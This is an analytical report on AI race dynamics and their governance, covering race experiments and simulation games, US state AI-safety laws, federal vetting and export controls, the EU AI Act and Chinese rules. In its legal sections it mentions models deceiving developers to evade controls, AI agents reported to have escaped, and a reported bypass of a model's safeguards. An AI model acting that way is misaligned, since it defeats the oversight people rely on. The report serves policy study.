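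The model fits the volunteers' choices poorly unless it includes a lot of randomness. At β = 2, it predicts almost no unsafe play at the 90% level, where people chose unsafe 56% of the time. The fit is best at β = 0.01, where a player who meets a strategy worth 50 units more, half the prize, has a 62% chance of adopting it, not much better than a coin toss. Almost any set of strategies would look plausible with that much randomness, so the fit is weak evidence that people think this way.

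The biggest difference between this game and the danger from AI is that the game's setback hits only the winner, so a player can avoid the risk by coming second. In the simulation at the 90% level, a player who starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe opponent finishes half a step behind and keeps about 16.6 units, while two players who are always unsafe can expect only 6.8 each. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including the company in second place and people who never entered the race.

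It is hard to say which way this biases the results. In the formal models, a company that bears only part of the harm is less careful, but some of the volunteers who gambled with their own £2 might have refused to gamble with someone else's money.

### Testing remedies on language models

Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown as remedies for later experiments to test. Some researchers have started with language models as players because they cost less than human participants.

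*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game in which language models play AI developers, regulators and users. Giving regulators incentives to do their job worked when users trusted the system fully, but cooperation could break down when users made their trust conditional. The models were also less trusting and less cooperative than the game theory predicted, and the level of trust varied by model.

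That last result makes it risky to apply the others to people, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons for doubt. The researchers had seven language models play the Fernández Domingos and Han race, in versions with two to five companies, after checking whether the models understood it. Models could recite the rules accurately and still lose track of the score or miscalculate expected earnings. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing the format of their answers, sometimes changed their later moves even though the rules were the same.

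Pham and colleagues also found no consistent effect of adding competitors, although most formal models predict more danger with more companies. Some of the language models playing the game could not keep track of the race, so this result is very weak evidence against that prediction. For the same reason, showing that a remedy works on language models does not show that it would work on a company's managers.

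### Games with experts and officials

Simulation games are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their players know the subject and have time to argue. One of the longest-running games about AI races is Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams usually play governments, such as China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. They play around a table with cards and dice for four to five hours. The designers also built an online version, but its players tended to lose interest or start answering email.

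*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that companies in the games generally raced each other, "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its technology.

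"Generally", "often" and "sometimes" summarize what the facilitators remember, and even an exact count would not give the probability of a war. The designers decide what the cards and dice can do, and they kept refining the game during those years. People who choose to play a game about an AI race probably expect to race, and attacking a rival is much easier when nobody dies. The people reporting the lessons also include the game's creators, who have some reason to find it instructive.

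The gap between what firms told governments and what they did internally is still worth taking seriously. It can arise without unusual malice when a government relies on a company's assurances because it cannot see how the company spends its money. Transparency laws have the same weakness if nobody checks the company's conduct against its published policy.

Who plays the government, or who governs, also matters. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that race conditions are "very sensitive" to changes of power in the United States. He added that safety can sometimes remain a priority if a government treats it as part of national security.

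Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have studied governments more closely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advise the US president. They first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has already succeeded and asks for government support.

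Participants who believed that the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. This comparison is more informative than a tally of outcomes because everyone faced the same scenario with different beliefs. The pattern also fits the formal models, in which whether a competitor races can depend on its beliefs about the prize and the danger. But participants may have arrived with a general view of China that shaped both their beliefs and their advice.

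*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that tested how well governments cope once something has gone wrong. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded FlowGPT, a model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of the risk. They spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting their own mistake.

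In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT. The organisers wrote this into the script, so it is not evidence of how likely such a release is. The officials' difficulties are better evidence, because the officials knew their own institutions and still could not find an independent way to check the developer's claims. International negotiations were also too slow to help during the crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted agreed thresholds for declaring an emergency and independent experts who could evaluate models, both of which a government would have to arrange beforehand.

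Girven describes 52 sessions of such exercises that RAND's team ran across nine scenarios, and writes that their aim is preparedness, not prediction.

### From players to boards, investors and governments

A volunteer in the online race had two minutes for each decision and about £2 at stake. A company's board has weeks, legal advice and employees who can object or resign, all of which could make it more careful. It also has billions of dollars at stake and may have promised investors rapid growth, which could make it less careful. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more. It is most useful for suggesting what to look for in real companies, particularly whether one company's cut in safety work leads its rivals to cut theirs.

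The online race included no investors, so nobody could withdraw funding from a company that slowed down or from one that refused to. An investor who owns shares in only one developer may press it to hurry, while an investor in several gains less when one developer takes customers from another and could lose money on all of them after a disaster.

The exercises are better evidence of what government officials know than of whether they would make politically risky decisions. Officials who cannot assess a model in a simulated crisis would probably have the same trouble in a real one, unless they had built the capacity in the meantime. The exercises are weaker evidence of whether a minister would shut down a company that the state had funded, because no player could lose an election over it.

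A better test of remedies would randomly assign people to race with or without a rival, an inspector or a binding agreement, and make both players bear the loss from a disaster. If inspection reduced unsafe play, that would support the conclusion from formal models that seeing a rival's conduct can sustain restraint. But the experiment would not show whether inspection works when companies can lobby against the inspector, move abroad or hide a second AI model.

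## What US law requires and what it can stop

Inspection can restrain a company only if the inspector has enough access and authority. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier AI, so in the United States those powers come mainly from California, New York and Illinois. Their laws require developers to disclose a good deal but don't authorize any official to halt a model. The federal government has nevertheless taken one model off the market, using a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

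### Three state laws with one design

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025), and New York and Illinois later modeled laws on it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, though some of its duties begin a year later. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

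The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers of these models, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

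A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. None of the laws limits how dangerous a model may be or specifies which safeguards it needs. But they make it illegal for a company to break its published framework, and their most important effect is to turn these voluntary promises into legal duties.

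| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Report when a model is released | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule of the company's choosing | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | As in New York |
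| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

California's AI law protects employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A covered employee can sue over retaliation. Once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would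 have done the same thing without the warning. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for warnings. Illinois copied much of this, but neither state's AI law covers warnings to journalists.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025). The policy-tracking firm MultiState reported that the bill would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*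 (2026). The changes removed both the safeguards requirement and the prohibition.

Hochul's objection has merit, since nobody has agreed how much AI risk is unreasonable. Salib replies that every law contains some vague terms and that a flexible standard is useful when nobody yet knows the best precautions. Courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant case by case, probably after something had gone wrong. The amended act avoids that uncertainty by letting the company decide what level of risk to accept.

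### A dangerous model kept in-house

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million operates in all three states and finishes training a model above the threshold on 1 February 2027. Its testers find that the model can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. A rival is ahead, and the managers want their own researchers to start using the model right away to speed up work on its successor.

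The company does not have to report the discovery, because a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used is not a "critical safety incident". The term covers only harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with the model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

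The company also does not have to publish anything about the model. The public report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which all three laws define as making it available to a third party. Internal use does not count as deployment, and neither does giving the model to an outsider mainly for evaluation.

Its safety framework may be an obstacle. If the framework rules out using such a model without certain safeguards, using it without them is a violation in California and New York. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. But the company is allowed to change its framework, and then has 30 days, until 3 March, to publish the new version and a justification. No statute defines an adequate justification, so it might be enough for the company to say that a rival is ahead. The researchers could use the model for a month before anyone outside the company knew that the rule had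 changed.

The company would have to send all three states a summary of any assessment it had made of the risks from internal use. On a quarterly schedule, that summary would be due by about 1 May. These summaries are confidential, so the public and the company's rivals would not see them. If the company later decided to sell the model, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release.

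No official could use any of the three statutes to stop the internal use. An attorney general who learned of it, perhaps from a protected employee, could sue for a fine if the company had broken its framework or lied about it. California's attorney general could also pass the employee's report to the federal government.

New York and Illinois have a provision that resembles a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers things like ownership, addresses and contacts, and neither state can reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

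### The state laws and the five tests

The laws' coverage is fairly good. They apply to the leading American developers, and New York's applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. But the computing power a model uses while answering questions does not count towards the threshold, and a well-funded start-up with little revenue is not a "large" developer, so it needs no safety framework. It must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models, though the main fines in all three states apply only to large developers. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

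All three laws fail the second test, since none of them confers stopping power.

The timing of these reports is not much better. New York's 72-hour deadline is a real improvement on California's 15 days, but both begin only after an incident, and most kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers would probably not trigger a report if it injured nobody and did not deceive its developer. The quarterly summaries could give earlier warning, but a lot can happen in three months if models are helping to build their successors.

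Only the attorneys general can sue for the main fines. The smallest company that counts as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation. That fine is also a tiny fraction of the penalty that the formal models suggest would be needed to make rushing unprofitable. A fine may still embarrass a company, particularly one that markets itself as careful, and fines would add up over several violations.

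Illinois's audits could make breaches easier to find. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and provide the unredacted documents the auditor needs. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. But the company chooses the auditor, who checks whether it has substantially followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

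Critics in Illinois doubted that anyone could do the audits properly. John Curran, a Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing in an early version of the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, CNHI reported. Legislators then required auditors to have demonstrated competence. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards or certification. That objection is reasonable for the first few audits, but standards in other fields have often developed because auditors needed them.

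The fifth test is whether a protection holds when rivals do not comply. The duties in the state laws still apply to a company when a competitor breaks them, and they bind its domestic rivals too. But a company may write a clause into its own framework that lets it relax safeguards in response to competitors. If it later relaxes a safeguard under that clause, it has followed its framework and broken no law.

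### The White House against state laws

Even these modest laws have met federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order meant to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race" by pre-empting or penalising burdensome state regulation (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It also told White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform framework that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed such a framework. If it did, SB 53 would not apply where the framework pre-empted it.

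White House pressure appears to have helped stop a bill in Utah. HB 286, sponsored by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, used the same thresholds as California's law. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those running popular chatbots that children could reach would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the White House with helping to stop it.

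The letter had no legal force, and apart from the child protection plan, HB 286 closely resembled a law already in force in California. If the White House found even that bill unacceptable, it would presumably resist a state law that could stop a developer more strongly. But its opposition has had limited effect. After the December order, New York finished amending its act and Illinois passed SB 315. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

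### Federal vetting without a statute

The federal government relies on voluntary agreements with companies to test their models before release, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so later, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. A company can still withhold a model from CAISI or release it before testing is finished.

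The government wanted more after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an early draft would have made vetting mandatory and a later one allowed 90 days.

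Legally, the government can vet a model before release only if the company agrees. The order cites the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws in general but names no statute that would support compulsory vetting, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not have made vetting mandatory without a statute and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so.

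Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took a step that looked less voluntary, applying export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a company that sells to millions of people cannot easily check their nationality. Anthropic removed Fable for everyone. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, the government later accepted the model's release after long negotiations in which Anthropic had to demonstrate the filters that made it refuse dangerous requests.

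Then, on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The wider launch received approval in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the two cases amount to licensing without any authority from Congress. Although the institute is a critic of Trump, it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to secret and unlimited discretion, which could favour one company over another.

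Officials finished the vetting framework in early August, after both cases. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government has used the finished framework to delay or change a release.

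The June cases do show that the federal government can stop a release in practice. Leicht thinks companies go along because they fear what the government might do if they refuse, and that no developer will now risk releasing a frontier model without asking. Unlike the state laws, this influence can work within days and apply to every American developer, but it depends on officials' priorities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary because it followed an apparent report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards, rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold.

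It also leaves out much of the danger. The classified test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that passes could still help design a disease or deceive its developer. Government access is tied to release, so it would never begin for the company in the worked case, which keeps its model in-house. CAISI or the National Security Agency might learn about the model if the company volunteered the information, but neither could order the company to stop using it.

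### Emergency powers and chip controls

A president who wanted to stop internal use would have to look to older laws. Leicht names the Defense Production Act and the two main sets of export regulations, one for weapons and one for civilian goods with military uses.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies fill government orders before other orders and provide information about their industry. In 2023, President Biden used it to require reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the states now use, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. The act also lets a president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. A president might try to use this power to take computing capacity away from a dangerous project, but Congress did not design the act for that, and the company could ask a court to block the order.

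Export controls could also affect internal use, because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. An order like the one in June might force a company to keep those employees away from a model, but the company could comply by letting only its American staff use it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block transactions with foreign parties during a declared emergency, is likewise better suited to blocking a sale to a foreign government than to stopping an American company's work on its own computers.

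All these powers work quickly once an official decides to use them, but that official must first know about the danger and be willing to hold back an American company in what the president describes as a race. The leading developers are also useful to the government, and an administration that fears losing to China may be reluctant to stop them on uncertain evidence.

The United States uses export controls more consistently to slow China. It restricts sales of the advanced chips needed to train models, though enforcement has been uneven. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas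 data centres. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before handing the case to the Justice Department in late 2025.

Chip controls could indirectly reduce the danger of a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a wider margin can take more precautions and still stay ahead. If American developers were far enough ahead of Chinese ones, the US government could make them slow down with less fear of losing the lead. But chip controls do not require anyone to use the extra time for safety. They also do not affect the margins between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can all still buy the chips.

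### Liability and the November lawsuit

People injured by an AI model can already sue its developer. In a negligence case, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The state AI laws leave such claims intact and may help them, because a plaintiff can use a company's breach of its published framework as evidence. New York's act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, such as a criminal who misused the model.

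The threat of damages can make a company more careful before anything goes wrong, and no official has to notice the danger first. It works best for harms the company could pay for. As Trout pointed out in his argument for insurance, damage beyond what a company owns costs it nothing extra. The US Department of Transportation values a life at roughly $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that rate, a million deaths would come to about $13 trillion, more than any company is worth. In the worked case, nobody has been injured yet, so nobody can claim damages.

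California's unfair competition law is more promising because it lets a court order a company to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, not just compensate those it harmed. The attorney general can sue under it, and so can a private party that has lost money or property because of the practice. A company that violated its safety framework would be breaking SB 53, so a court might order it to comply. That order would be stronger than a $1 million fine, but the company could amend the framework that the court was enforcing.

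On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

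The warnings are unusual evidence, since few industries have executives who describe their own products this way. But an executive who calls the whole industry dangerous has not admitted that any particular company practice is unlawful. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show a loss of their own. A judge would have to decide which models are too advanced and under what conditions work on them could resume, and California courts sometimes decline unfair-competition cases that would draw them into complex economic policy.

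If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind five competitors at once, but not Chinese developers or any American company not named in the lawsuit. The defendants could also prolong an appeal for years.

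## European and Chinese law and agreements between states

The European Union has gone further than any American state. Since 2 August 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has been able to ask a developer to take a dangerous model off the European market and to fine one that refuses. Chinese regulators can block a public AI service before it launches, although they screen it mainly for forbidden content. It is much less clear that either has authority over a model that a company uses only on its own computers, and no agreement between states covers such models.

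### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for model developers on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can add a model below the line if its abilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the line itself without a new statute. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the articles, which impose four duties on the developer:

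- test the model by current methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

The European law covers more than the American laws do. It has no revenue threshold, so it can apply to a well-funded start-up with few customers. It also applies to companies that offer their models in Europe, wherever they are based. Developers of open-weight models are not exempt once a model is in the systemic-risk class.

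The second duty is the most important difference because it requires a company to reduce the risk, and the Commission can disagree with the company about whether it has done enough. However, the Act does not define how much reduction is enough.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), is the part relevant to catastrophe.

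A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework and always examine four dangers. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists them as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The company must also assign responsibility for these risks at every level of the organisation, according to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company writes the criteria for "acceptable" itself, so the Code does not supply the missing numerical limit either.

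Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models, and how it expects to improve the model over the next six months. That could give officials an early view of recursive self-improvement, if the company is candid.

The Code requires companies to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter for most incidents. But the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches that hurt nobody, and the state laws leave out most of these.

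The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting to legal uncertainties and to measures that it said "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

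A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while Meta, which did not sign, has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code therefore has more force than an ordinary voluntary promise, because a company that abandons it still has legal duties under the Act.

### The power to withdraw a model

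The Commission's enforcement powers began a year after the duties did. Under *Article 92* of the Act, it can evaluate a model when a developer's information is insufficient or when it suspects a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, it can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

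For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation but only about a sixtieth of the $95 billion fine calculated in the earlier example. The 3% is based on the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue has since grown tenfold would pay at most 0.3% of its current revenue.

Having to withdraw a model from Europe could cost much more. If Europe supplied a fifth of that company's revenue, losing the market for a year would cost it $10 billion. This gives Europe a real power to stop a model, which no American state has, but only within Europe. The developer could keep selling the model elsewhere and training its successor in California, and a company that expected to win the rest of the world market might accept the loss.

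The power may also be slow to use. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before it asks for access or measures, and the Commission must hear the company before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel the fine. None of the three articles sets the Commission a deadline. In June the American government got a model off the market within days, with much less legal process.

So far the Commission has preferred to talk with companies, and in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* it describes technical dialogues as its "first tool of choice", to continue after August as before. Dialogue is a sensible way to learn about an unfamiliar technology, and companies may disclose more in informal talks than they would under investigation. But on 29 August the Commission sent its first binding requests for information, which included questions to developers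 of some of the most advanced models about security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By early December it was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped that summer, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

### Models that stay inside the company

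Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), contains two research exemptions. One covers models and systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It is an open question whether either exemption covers a company's everyday use of an unreleased model.

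Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that most internal use is not exempt from the Act's duties for models. A company that wants useful work from a model connects it to tools and data, which turns it into what the Act calls an "AI system". The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". According to Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market, so the duties apply.

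On this reading the scientific exemption is narrow, because a general-purpose model that also writes product code or legal memos has more than one purpose. Pistillo compares the Act with EU chemicals law, which also treats scientific research more leniently than product research. Chemicals law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts a trial in a full-scale factory as product research. By analogy, a few researchers studying a model in isolation would be doing scientific research, while thousands of agents helping to build the next commercial model would be doing product research.

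A developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that a San Francisco company running a model for its San Francisco staff is not using it "in the Union", although Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if the system's output is used in Europe. They could also cite Recital 97, which excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. Building next year's product seems essential to providing it, but a court might disagree.

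A European Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. This lets the Commission investigate an escape, but the rules do little to prevent one because they don't apply until the model has already got out.

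The company in the earlier example secretly starts using a model with expert knowledge of biological weapons. If it planned to release the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission while still developing it. Officials would then know that the model existed, which American laws don't guarantee. If the company had signed the Code, it would also have promised not to use the model until it judged the risk acceptable. But if it intended to keep the model in California permanently, it could argue that the Act did not apply at all. Outsiders would be least likely to notice a loss of control in that case.

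### Staff, delays and competitiveness

The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and the Act's 60-member scientific panel began work only after its appointment in June 2026, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI* of reporting by *The New York Times*. A unit that size can read reports and question companies, but it would struggle to test several frontier models at once while also following how each company uses its unreleased ones, though it can hire outside experts. When legislators amended the Act in July, they wrote in a recital that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff and money, but a recital does not create a budget.

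That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is the clearest case of Europe relaxing its AI rules. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The official reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance was costing more than expected. Other changes explicitly aimed to improve competitiveness.

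This delay did not apply to the duties for the most advanced models, and the enforcement powers over them started on time. For catastrophic risk, the delay is therefore much weaker evidence that Europe has given up on AI safety than critics sometimes suggest. The amendment strengthened the AI Office's authority over systems that companies build on their own models, with provisions for on-site inspections. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, on the ground that such codes have "limited legal effect".

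The pressure is more visible in what Europe has not yet done. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on these models during negotiations on the Act, and that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. Parekh recounts that in September 2026 senior EU officials discussed whether tougher rules would harm the EU economically and geopolitically if nobody else followed, and reached no conclusion. Enforcement also causes diplomatic friction, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

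### What Chinese rules cover

China's main binding rules for companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. It must also label generated content, use lawful training data and stop the service from producing banned material. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

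Registration lets Chinese officials block a service before the public can use it, a power that no American state has. But a company passes mainly by showing that its model will not produce content that is politically forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise illegal. Some of this work may help against misuse, because a company that can reliably make a model refuse one kind of question can use similar methods on questions about weapons. Passing does not establish whether the model could deceive its developer or help design a disease in ways that nobody thought to ask about.

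The Interim Measures also exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and use it internally outside these rules, much as an American one can.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses catastrophic risk more directly. Its second version, from September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chinese experts and officials evidently take these dangers seriously enough to write them down, which weakens the common claim that China would never consider restraint. But the framework is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a general commitment to monitor AI risks and strengthen safety supervision, but it set no capability threshold at which a developer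 must stop.

The Chinese government could probably halt a project that alarmed it without a specific statute, because it has more informal power over its companies than Western governments do. As with American emergency powers, this depends on officials learning of the danger and wanting to act, and outsiders would have trouble verifying that they had acted.

### Declarations, a hotline and "joint guardrails"

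Governments have signed several statements about AI safety, and the early ones addressed catastrophe most directly. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the following May, a smaller group without China agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds, and companies made separate pledges. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on AI's opportunities, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. The New Delhi summit in 2026 emphasised voluntary measures by industry.

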